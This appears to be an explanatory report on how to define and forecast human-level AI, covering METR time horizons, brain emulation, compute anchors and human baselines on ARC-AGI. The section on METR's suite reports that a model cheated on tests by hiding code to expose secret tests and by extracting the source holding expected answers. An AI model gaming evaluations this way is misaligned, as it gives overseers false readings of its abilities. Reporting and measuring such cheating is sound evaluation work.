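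For some kinds of task, the time people need is a poor guide to how hard the task is for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) mentions simple spatial reasoning, which can be quick for people but hard for AI, and other work that would take people extremely long but AI very little time. It also notes that software can score every task in the suite automatically, and that reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) works best on such tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback, than on less messy tasks of the same length, though they were improving at a similar pace on both.

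### Too few long tasks, and a model that cheats

To find where an agent's success rate crosses 50 per cent, METR needs some tasks that the agent usually completes and some that it usually fails. METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January and increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but the suite still had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

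In June, cheating made one time horizon result almost uninterpretable. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with its standard agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions that would reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted the source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depends on how METR treats these attempts.

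| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. It is so wide because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other test results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

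Counting cheating as failure seems the most sensible rule for a forecast about useful work, because a client who needs a working program can't use one that only passes the tests by cheating. But this rule may understate what the model can do, since a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the problem without cheating. Two forecasters who agree on the model, the tasks and the success rate could still reach estimates 260 hours apart unless they agree in advance on how to count cheating.

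METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on work relevant to speeding up AI research, and its full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks, with estimates of how long they take people. It also includes more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Models designed new AI tests for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

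Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can reportedly finish checkable tasks that take a person about a week, and that length is reportedly doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, attributes these figures to The Information. If these figures hold, the task length would pass a working month of 167 hours in the first half of 2027. Kwa and colleagues' original trend put that point between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

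No particular time horizon marks human level, because people complete projects that take years and also fail at plenty of short tasks. A forecaster who uses time horizons has to choose a length and say why it matters.

### The same measure inside a company

Some of the best evidence on whether these horizons apply to real work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed its research tasks without help in 2026. The upper half of the table gives these estimates, and the lower half applies METR's formula to them, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges.

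| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The horizon more than doubled in seven months at 50 per cent reliability but hardly moved at 80 per cent. Two points are weak evidence for a trend, however, and the 80 per cent figures lie far below the range OpenAI reported. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also finds slow growth at 80 per cent, writing that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

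Naam's conclusion that the famous charts are badly misleading about current ability may be too strong for the 50 per cent horizon. If an insider works 5 to 18 times as fast as a contractor, a task that takes a contractor 40 hours would take an insider between two and eight hours, which is consistent with OpenAI's figure of 2.2 hours. The comparison assumes that OpenAI estimated how long its insiders would take, and that METR's small test applies to other work. The lack of growth in the 80 per cent horizon is harder to explain this way. It fits the view that real work contains many short tasks that models fail for reasons unrelated to length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run its models.

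So a forecast based on METR's chart may be about right for checkable tasks given to a newcomer, but years too early for work that an employer would leave unsupervised.

### Profit as a definition

The crudest measure of work is the money it brings in. Audited accounts could settle whether a system had met a profit-based definition, such as the $100 billion threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered. But profit is a poor measure of ability. The iPhone example from Hendrycks and colleagues shows that a product can earn billions without being intelligent, and an intelligent system can also earn little. If five companies had equally capable systems, competition might push prices down until none of them made much profit. A company that gave its system away would never reach the threshold, even if the system could do every job.

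This objection is much weaker against broad tests of work such as GDPval, which covers 44 occupations. A phone can't write a legal brief or an engineering report, so it would score nothing on GDPval however well it sold. A bundle of narrow programs might do well, but it would have to cover all of those occupations.

Hendrycks and colleagues raise another objection, which does apply to the broad tests. They distinguish human-level AI from "economy-level AI", which has the combined skills of many specialists. Mazeika and colleagues accept this distinction and say their index measures economy-level AI. Its projects come from hundreds of freelancers, and hardly anyone could do both the architecture and the animation. An AI with a perfect score could therefore do well more than any one person can, and an AI that matches a typical adult could still score low.

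### Passing one kind of test and failing the other

The main argument for work measures is that they are close to the consequences people care about, such as unemployment. They also require no theory of how the mind is divided. However, they depend on the economy. GDPval's occupations reflect American wages in 2024, and if AI makes some of that work very cheap, the same list will represent a smaller share of what people are paid to do.

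Memory is probably the clearest case in which the two kinds of proxy give different results. GDPval's requests, the freelance briefs and METR's tasks are all self-contained, so a system that forgot everything between assignments could get full marks on all of them. On the Hendrycks battery, the same system would lose all ten points for long-term memory storage and could not score above 90. It might also disappoint an employer, who expects a worker to remember a client's complaints from one month to the next.

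The reverse case is a system with every ability of a well-educated adult but no training in a trade. It could score 100 on the battery and fail nearly every project in the Remote Labor Index, as most graduates presumably would if asked to animate a product advertisement. Such a system could learn, so a few months of training might close the gap. Until then, it would fulfill a forecast based on the battery but not one based on freelance work.

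## Using a faithful brain simulation as the reference case

Every test battery and list of jobs leaves something out, and critics can always argue that the missing part was what mattered. A faithful brain simulation is one way around this, because it would have all of a person's mental abilities. If a computer reproduced everything that a certain woman's brain does, it would remember her childhood, do her job and laugh at the same jokes. It would be human-equivalent by construction, however many separate abilities make up intelligence.

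Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned this old science fiction idea into a technical roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, after a workshop in Oxford. Researchers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run it on a suitable computer. Sandberg and Bostrom thought this goal was well defined, whereas AI researchers had no clear measure of how far they were from success.

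Emulation also needs less theory than other routes to AI. Someone could copy a mechanical clock gear by gear without understanding why it keeps time. The builders of an emulation would need to know what the parts of a brain are and how each one responds to its neighbours, but they might never learn how the parts produce intelligence. They would still need to understand enough to recognise which data matter and to test the result.

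### What would count as success

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation from a simulation. In their stricter definition, a system has a state x that changes over time and produces an output O:

x(t + 1) = f(input, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

One system simulates another if it gives nearly the same outputs when it starts in nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the other system only if both also follow the same internal rule, once we translate the states of one into those of the other.

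A program that has matched a person on every question so far might still fail on the next one. Suppose one calculator multiplies by repeated addition, and another looks up answers in a table that stops at 12 × 12. Both give 56 for 7 × 8, but only the first can do 13 × 13. A faithful brain simulation copies the person's internal workings, which gives us a reason to expect the match to continue.

No emulation could match the original exactly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, meaning tiny differences grow until two nearly identical systems do different things. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest the looser standard that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then do something the woman might have done, though not necessarily what she would have done that day.

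They list these criteria for success:

| Criterion | What researchers would have |
|---|---|
| 1a. Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at one scale, and how they interact |
| 1b. Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2. Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined |
| 3. Functional emulation | A running model with basic activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep or wakefulness |
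| 4. Species-generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5. Individual emulation | Activity more like that of the original brain than of any other brain |
| 6a. Social role-fit emulation | A model that can fill a social role, such as a normally human job |
| 6b. Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c. Personal identity emulation | A continuation of the original person |

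The first three criteria describe milestones short of an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom set aside the last three because they are poorly understood and hard to turn into observations. Criterion 4, a generic emulation, would be enough for most forecasts of human-level AI, since a mind can be human-level without being a particular person's. But criterion 5, an emulation of a particular person, helps with William Uther's puzzle about whether to judge a machine before or after 20 years of training. An emulation of a particular adult would start with that adult's memories and skills, whereas a generic one might have only the capacity to acquire them.

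### How much detail a brain needs

Whole brain emulation is feasible only if modellers can leave out most of the physics. They can do this only if the brain has scale separation, meaning that its large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on the details of what happens at much smaller scales. Computers have scale separation, so a programmer can predict the result of a calculation without tracking the electrons, but turbulent fluids don't. Nobody has shown whether the brain has it, or at what scale.

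Sandberg and Bostrom describe eleven possible levels of detail, each adding to the one before, and estimate the memory and processing power needed for most of them. Processing power is in FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer performs each second. The last column shows when $1 million would buy enough processing power to simulate a human brain in real time. The earlier date comes from the trend in supercomputers and the later one from the trend in ordinary computers.

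| Level | What the model represents | Memory (terabytes) | FLOP/s | Earliest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-level modules, as in early AI | – | – | – |
| 2 | Connections between brain regions | 0.00003 | – | – |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 | 2008–2023 |
| 4 | Firing of individual neurons | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents within each neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033–2068 |
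| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules, including neurotransmitters | 10^6 | 10^25 | 2044–2087 |
| 7 | Proteins and gene activity | 10^7 | 10^26 | 2048–2093 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^8 | 10^27 | 2052–2100 |
| 9 | Where those complexes are in the cell | 10^9 | 10^30 | 2063–2119 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 | 2111–2201 |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | – | – | – |

In an informal poll, most workshop participants chose levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about simpler models, and two thought that early emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9. Level 6 needs ten million times the processing power of level 4. The estimates are also rough. For level 4, Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10^15 connections, ten operations for each, and 1,000 updates a second, which gives 10^19 operations a second, ten times the figure in their table.

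Actual hardware progress fell between the two trends. In 2020 a $10,000 chip could perform up to 10^14 FLOP/s, so $1 million would have bought about 10^16. The faster trend would have reached a hundred times that by 2019, while the slower one would not have reached even 10^15 until 2023.

### The brain as a yardstick for hardware

Some well-known early forecasts used the brain only to estimate how much computing power would match it, which is a much weaker use than simulating it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He estimated that a computer would need about 10^9 calculations a second to do the retina's job of detecting edges and movement, and scaled this up to about 10^14 for the brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which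 gives 2 × 10^16.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked more than 30 experts and compared several methods for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. He relied most on counting the signals between neurons. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), gives the main steps:

1. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons.
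2. Each neuron fires roughly 0.1 to 1 times a second, so between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross synapses every second.
3. Modelling the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 operations, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.
4. Modelling how 10^11 neurons decide whether to fire, at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s each, gives the same range again.

Carlsmith thought that learning and the brain's other forms of signalling would probably fit within that range. When he tried Moravec's method, the answer depended heavily on what he assumed the retina does. Moravec's retina figure gave 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Newer neural networks that predict the retina's signals gave 10^16 to 10^20, though they may use far more computation than the task requires. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and saw less than a 10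 per cent chance that it would take more than 10^21.

Carlsmith's best guess is ten million times lower than Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for level 5, but both can be right. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated what it would take to reproduce the brain's internal workings, whereas Carlsmith asked what would be enough to perform the same tasks. He compares the question to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out how many would be enough for a new one. The count isn't necessarily the smallest number that would do, and if the old bridge is steel, it isn't clear what an "equivalent" number of bricks would mean.

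The hardware yardstick is a poor definition of human-level AI. In 2020, ten of those $10,000 chips could together reach Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, and one was enough by Moravec's estimate, but neither setup could do what a brain does without the right software. Moravec and Kurzweil knew that software was a separate problem, and Carlsmith stressed that training an AI system takes far more computation than running it afterwards. One image-recognition network needed about a billion times as many operations to train as it needs to classify a single picture.

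### Cotra's biological anchors

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his estimates in a 2020 draft report that tried to deal with this problem. She asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she made six guesses at how many operations the training would take with 2020 algorithms. She gave the six a combined weight of 90 per cent and left 10 per cent for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

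The lifetime anchor estimates training computation from the computation a brain performs while growing up. A brain that ran at 10^15 FLOP/s for 32 years, or about 10^9 seconds, would perform 10^24 operations. Cotra's median was 10,000 times higher, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. The evolution anchor counts the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons. The genome anchor assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

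The other three anchors start from a neural network that does about as much computation as the brain for each second of experience. They differ in their horizon, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better. Someone guessing the next word of a sentence finds out almost at once whether they were right, but a company director might wait years to learn whether a strategy worked. Cotra's short horizon runs from one second to 17 minutes, the medium horizon from 17 minutes to 12 days, and the long horizon from 12 days to 32 years.

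Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, compares Cotra's assumptions with what happened. She expected effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She was close on spending and chip prices, but she expected algorithms to improve by about 30 per cent a year and they improved by 200 per cent. Her estimate of algorithmic progress relied mainly on one study of image recognition, and she had warned that she had researched this part least.

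To see what the error does to the dates, we can start from GPT-3, which took about 10^23 operations to train in 2020, and apply each growth rate:

| Anchor | Median operations | Cotra's weight | Reached at 3.6-fold growth | Reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10^32 | 15% | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 2038 | 2030 |
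| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10^37 | 20% | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2052 | 2038 |

These are simple extrapolations, and spending can't keep growing at this pace indefinitely. Cotra capped it at 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP. Her full model gave transformative AI an 8 per cent chance before 2030 and 47 per cent before 2050. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, its estimate for AGI moved to 2030.

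Present training runs have therefore passed only the lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor, so the others remain untested. By late 2026 effective compute would be a little over 10^29 operations, which is more than Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor, but AI has not yet had an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. This is some evidence against that anchor, although a transformative model might take years to change the economy. Cotra had also given the lifetime anchor little weight.

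Astral Codex Ten rules out the "seconds" version because METR's time horizons already run to hours. This seems to confuse how quickly training gives useful feedback, which is Cotra's horizon, with the length of task that a trained model can complete, which is what METR measures. If a model learns mostly from quick feedback and can then work for hours, the short horizon becomes more plausible. Her median for the short horizon is still about a thousand times greater than the estimate for 2026.

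Another critic argues in *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* that estimating how much compute AGI needs was always the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It is too early to be sure she got it wrong, but the critic is right that this estimate is the part that matters for judging her method. The past six years have tested her growth rates much more than her anchors. They have also made the choice of anchor less important, because the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors give dates nine years apart at the growth she assumed, but only five years apart at the measured growth.

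The anchors estimate a quantity of computation. They do not specify what a human-level system must be able to do, so a forecaster who uses them must define the event separately.

### Worms, flies and a disputed upload

Emulation defines an event, but someone has to check that it has happened. Animals are the obvious place to practise. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the computers of 2008 could already run detailed models of the brain of a snail, an ant or a fruit fly. They expected computing power and the cost of large-scale scanning to be the main obstacles to larger brains. The OpenWorm project has spent years trying to build a digital version of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, but sceptics can still point out that no convincing version exists.

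A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly they connect or how each one responds, and this causes much of the difficulty. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, concludes that the main bottleneck is experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. Nobody has recorded the activity of any organism's whole brain at the level of single neurons, so researchers have no complete record to compare with a model's activity. The report still considers faithful emulations of animals with under a million neurons, such as flies and bees, increasingly plausible. They might arrive within a decade and cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

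For a few days in March 2026, Eon Systems appeared to have built a faithful simulation of a fruit fly's brain. The company released a video of a virtual fly, and its chief executive seemed to confirm that it had uploaded a fruit fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the model had over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Eon took the wiring from electron microscope images and connected the model to a simulated body, which produced several behaviours.

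Fly researchers objected strongly, and some accused Eon of gross misrepresentation. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* explains that Eon had combined existing models of a fly's brain and body. The critics also asked how the brain controlled the body, since there seemed to be no model of the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. If there was none, other software must have turned the brain's signals into steps, and a viewer can't tell how much of the walking came from that software. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Eon adviser Kenneth Hayworth said he had told the company not to claim an upload without "damn good evidence".

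The critics have the better case. By Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria, the wiring of a whole fly brain is most of a brain database, and a running model that responds to its surroundings might be a step towards criterion 3. Criterion 4 would require the fly's full range of behaviour, including learning, which a short video can't show. Criterion 5 would require knowing how that particular fly behaved before its brain was imaged. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes research on brain emulation, responded to the episode by calling for agreed success criteria and validation measures for each kind of emulation.

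Researchers have better checks than watching a video. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest generating an artificial brain whose wiring is known, cutting it into virtual slices, and seeing whether the reconstruction software recovers the original network. They also suggest running the same small circuit at several levels of detail to find out how much can be left out before its behaviour changes. A fly model that merely imitates walking would probably fail a demanding test in which researchers write down their predictions, then silence the same few neurons in the model and in real flies.

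Human brains are far beyond this stage. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2023 Wellcome Trust report that put the cost of imaging a mouse brain's 70 million neurons at $200 million to $300 million. Having people correct the traced wiring would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron. At that price, correcting the wiring of a human brain with 100 billion neurons would cost $10 trillion to $30 trillion, so automatic methods would have to replace nearly all human checking. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation a few decades away.

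### How far the equivalence goes

A successful emulation would be sufficient for human-level AI, but not necessary. AI systems can already complete some tasks that take a skilled person a day, without copying anyone's brain. A forecaster who waited for an emulation could therefore announce human-level AI decades late. The benchmark is still useful for checking whether forecasts are consistent. Anyone who gives a 20 per cent chance of a working human emulation by 2060 should give at least a 20 per cent chance of human-level AI by then, if their definition of AI includes emulations.

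Speed also complicates the comparison. Sandberg and Bostrom allow an emulation to run faster or slower than the original. The Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could perform roughly 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020. A level 5 emulation needs 10^22 FLOP/s, so even with enough memory, Fugaku would take about seven hours to simulate one second of thought. The average task in OpenAI's GDPval test, which takes an expert seven hours, would take this emulation 20 years. It would have the full mental abilities of a person but would be too slow to be useful to an employer. An emulation that ran a thousand times faster than a brain could do a year's office work in two hours, which no human can match.

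Copying causes a similar problem. Training a second surgeon takes many years, but anyone with the hardware could copy an emulated surgeon in the time it takes to transfer the file. A thousand copies would be no more capable than one, but they would affect employment far more than one person could. A forecast question about emulation therefore needs to specify a minimum speed and a maximum cost, and "human-equivalent" can describe only a single copy.

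The most awkward problem is that checking an emulation of a person requires tests, which the benchmark was supposed to make unnecessary. The likely scanning methods involve slicing the brain, so the person could not be tested afterward. Researchers would have to test them before the scan and then give the emulation the same tests, perhaps including a cognitive battery. Some differences should be expected, because the person's own answers would vary from day to day.

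If an emulation matched the original person's score on one test, that would be weak evidence that it was faithful. Suppose one person in ten would match her on any given test. If the tests were independent, ten would be enough to pick her out of ten billion people. But scores on mental tests are correlated, so in practice it would take more than ten. Questions about her memories would probably identify her faster than puzzles. Her friends could also question the emulation, which would be a Turing test with unusually well-informed judges.

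Even a perfect emulation would only be equivalent to the person whose brain was scanned. If that person could not do algebra, neither could the emulation, at least until someone taught it. Faithful emulations could therefore differ widely in ability. A copy of a Nobel-winning physicist's brain would be better at physics than most people, while a copy of the brain of someone with severe amnesia would fail the memory tests in the Hendrycks battery.

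## Choosing which people to compare with

Because people differ so much in ability, any definition of human-level AI has to specify a group of people, such as all adults or practising lawyers, and a statistic, such as the group's average or best score. Two forecasters who agree about everything a system can do may still disagree about whether it has reached human level because they chose different groups or statistics.

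Suppose 100 adults take a test of written Japanese, and only ten of them can read the language. A system that beats five of those ten, along with the 90 who can't read Japanese, is at the median of people with the skill but ahead of 95 of the 100 adults. Someone could truthfully call it average or better than 95 per cent of people, depending on the comparison group.

### The comparison groups in use

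Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly an American high-school diploma. They want to cover the full range of human ability, but also to predict how systems will cope with real situations, which often require knowledge that people acquire at school and develop fully only as adults. A forecaster who uses this group still has to name one or more countries, because the share of adults who finished secondary school varies widely between them.

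*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so the comparison group changes from task to task. For English writing, it includes only people who are literate and fluent in English. The exception is the lowest level of AGI, "Emerging", which a system reaches by equaling or slightly exceeding an unskilled person. For the higher levels, it must reach a given percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks.

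| Standard | Comparison group | What the system has to do |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's median profile | Representative adults with upper secondary education | Beat the median on all ten faculties |
| Hendrycks battery | "Well-educated adult" | Meet thresholds that range from average to the 90th percentile |
| Competent AGI | Adults with the skill | Reach the 50th percentile |
| Expert AGI | Adults with the skill | Reach the 90th percentile |
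| Exceptional AGI | Adults with the skill | Reach the 99th percentile |
| Superintelligence | Everyone | Beat 100% of people |
| Parity on GDPval | Professionals with 14 years' experience on average | Win as often as it loses |

Morris and colleagues think their Competent level best matches many existing definitions, including Shane Legg's, which requires a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. They place OpenAI's definition, which requires systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", two levels higher, at Exceptional. Both definitions refer only to people or humans, but on this reading Legg's means the median skilled adult and OpenAI's means the top 1% of skilled adults. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 question sets a standard between the two, the 90th-percentile professional.

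The best human is the least stable standard, because the top score depends on how many people took the test. If scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, as IQ scores roughly do, the best of 100 people will score about 138 on average, and the best of 10,000 will score about 158. The 99th percentile is 135 in both cases. Burnell and colleagues use the 99th percentile for their most demanding profile partly because it is hard to estimate how uncertain a maximum is.

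A median profile across ten faculties is more demanding than it looks, because a typical adult is not above the median on all ten. If the ten scores follow bell curves and each pair correlates at 0.5, which is near the usual figure for human mental tests, about one person in 11 would be above the median on all of them.

### Two testers and 1,729 crowd-workers

The ARC-AGI puzzles have unusually good data on human performance, which show how far apart different human baselines are. Two people tried the private tasks in the first version, ARC-AGI-1. They scored 97 and 98 per cent, and between them they solved every task. The public leaderboard used 98 per cent as its human score.

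In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested 1,729 people on the public tasks instead. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs for pay. Most participants got five tasks at random and had three attempts at each. After each attempt, they learned only whether it was right. About ten people tried each of the 400 tasks in the evaluation set, the harder of the two public sets.

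| Attempts allowed | Average success rate | Tasks that at least one person solved |
|---|---|---|
| One | 47.8% | 95.8% |
| Two | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| Three | 64.2% | 98.8% |

The "human score" for the same people on the same puzzles can therefore be 48 or 99 per cent. AI systems get two attempts at each ARC-AGI puzzle, so 60.2 per cent is a fairer comparison than the paper's main result of 64.2 per cent. Individual scores also varied widely around the average, with a third of participants solving every evaluation task they tried and a sixth solving none.

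In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76 per cent on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private tasks, or 88 per cent with far more computation. That put it above the average crowd-worker but below both of the original testers. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, first verified a score of 98 per cent in 2026, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Using a very good person rather than an average one as the standard therefore delayed "human level" on this test by more than a year. The crowd-workers were not tested on the semi-private tasks, but they would probably have averaged no higher on them, because the public evaluation tasks seem to be easier than the private ones.

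### What 100 per cent means on ARC-AGI-2

People find the second version harder than the first, even though the leaderboard gives humans a slightly higher score on it, 100 per cent. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested 407 people in person and kept a task only if at least two of them had solved all or part of it within two attempts. The 100 per cent means that every task passed this check, not that any person scored 100 per cent.

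Several other percentages describe the same group of testers:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 100% | Tasks that at least two people solved |
| 75% | Successful attempts after task selection, grouped by task |
| 66% | Successful attempts after task selection, counting each test grid separately |
| 62% | Successful attempts at all candidate test grids, including those later dropped |
| 60% | The average for the human panel that ARC Prize gave at launch |
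| 53% or less | The average on the 120 semi-private tasks used to score AI systems |

The 60 per cent figure appears in Johnivan (2025), *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’*. The last figure comes from a forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, and is based on a chart showing that about 4.8 people on average solved each semi-private task. ARC Prize says that nine or ten people tried each task on average, which gives a success rate of 53 per cent with nine people or 48 per cent with ten. This estimate is rough, but it is the most relevant of the six because it concerns the tasks that AI systems are scored on.

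The 53 and 100 per cent figures are consistent. If every tester had an independent 53 per cent chance of solving each task, about 99 per cent of the tasks would be solved by at least two of nine testers. The leaderboard compares this group result with a single AI system's score. It would be fairer to compare the system's score with the average tester's, or to run the system nine times and count the tasks it solves at least twice.

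In May 2025 no leading AI model scored above 5 per cent. By the end of the year, Chollet and colleagues had verified a score of 54 per cent for a version of Gemini 3 Pro with added software that repeatedly checked and improved its answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9 per cent. Both scores were about the same as the average tester's on the semi-private tasks. A model first passed the 60 per cent line in 2026. Gemini Deep Think's score of 85 per cent was also above the 75 per cent average, but below the panel's 100 per cent.

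It may be impossible for any individual to reach 100 per cent. The forum post suggests two reasons why the average tester did so poorly. Some tasks may be well designed but require an idea that most people don't happen to have. Others may have two or three equally reasonable answers, so even a perfect solver would sometimes choose one the designers did not intend. The first explanation would mean that AI systems could far surpass the average person, but the second would mean that part of the remaining gap does not reflect ability.

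### ARC-AGI-3 and the median finisher

In ARC-AGI-3, the player must work out the rules and the goal of a simple video game without instructions. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 paid members of the public, who had one attempt at each game. The technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), reports 486 participants across all 414 candidate games. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one.

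All ten players finished the easiest of the 25 public games, but only two of 14 finished the hardest. In 15 of the games, fewer than half the players finished. Overall, people finished 145 of their 342 plays, or 42 per cent. The private games, which decide the official AI scores, are harder for both people and machines, so people probably finish a smaller share of those.

With so few players, the success rate for any one game is also very uncertain. Two successes in 14 would be unsurprising if the true rate among such people were anywhere from about 4 to 40 per cent.

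ARC-AGI-3 also measures how many actions a player needs to finish each level. The score for a level is the square of the ratio of the human baseline to the system's action count, with a cap for unusually fast play. The baseline was originally the second-best human player's action count on that level, but in 2026 ARC Prize changed it to the median player's.

Suppose five people finish a level in 40, 50, 70, 90 and 130 actions, and an AI system takes 100. The system scores (50/100)², or 25 per cent, against the second-best player and (70/100)², or 49 per cent, against the median player. ARC Prize said it switched to the median player because of luck. On at least one level, players could not know the best route at the start, and one unlucky choice ruled out a low action count however well they played afterwards. In practice, the switch and a slightly higher cap together added only about half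 a percentage point to the scores of both people and AI systems.

The "median player" is the median only of the people who finished the level. If five out of 12 players finish, the median finisher is third out of 12, in the top quarter of those who tried. If only two or three people finish, the rule picks the second-best player, as before. Only two or three people finished the last level in five of the 25 public games.

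The average tester falls well short of 100 per cent on this scale. Later levels count for more (the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on), and unfinished levels score nothing. ARC Prize lists how far each player got in the five public games that had exactly ten players. Even if all of them had played with perfect efficiency, their average score would have been 67 per cent, and only 44 per cent on the hardest of the five.

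The best AI system scored 0.5 per cent when the benchmark came out in March 2026. In September, according to ARC Prize's page on the model, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness. The lower score may be higher than an average tester would get on the private games. The higher score is about what a system would get if it matched the median finisher on every level of every game, which probably no single tester could do.

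### Selection, pay and time limits

ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 both exclude anything that too few people could solve. More than 300 candidate tasks for ARC-AGI-2 failed the two-person rule, according to the forum post. When a game for ARC-AGI-3 failed, its developers watched recordings of people getting stuck and revised it. The claim that humans can solve everything is therefore partly a result of how ARC Prize built the tests.

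The *ARC-AGI-2* page says that ARC Prize also removed from the evaluation sets every task that any program had solved in a 2020 contest. This makes sense for a benchmark meant to find what people can do and machines can't, but it is a poor way to estimate how a system compares with people overall. A pocket calculator could look superhuman on a benchmark that kept only tasks that machines solve and most people fail, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers.

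Selection also makes people look better than they are, because some very hard tasks are selected by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a task, there is still a 26 per cent chance that at least two in a group of nine testers will solve it. The recorded success rate will then be at least two in nine, double the true rate. Using one group of people to choose the tasks and another to measure the human baseline avoids this problem.

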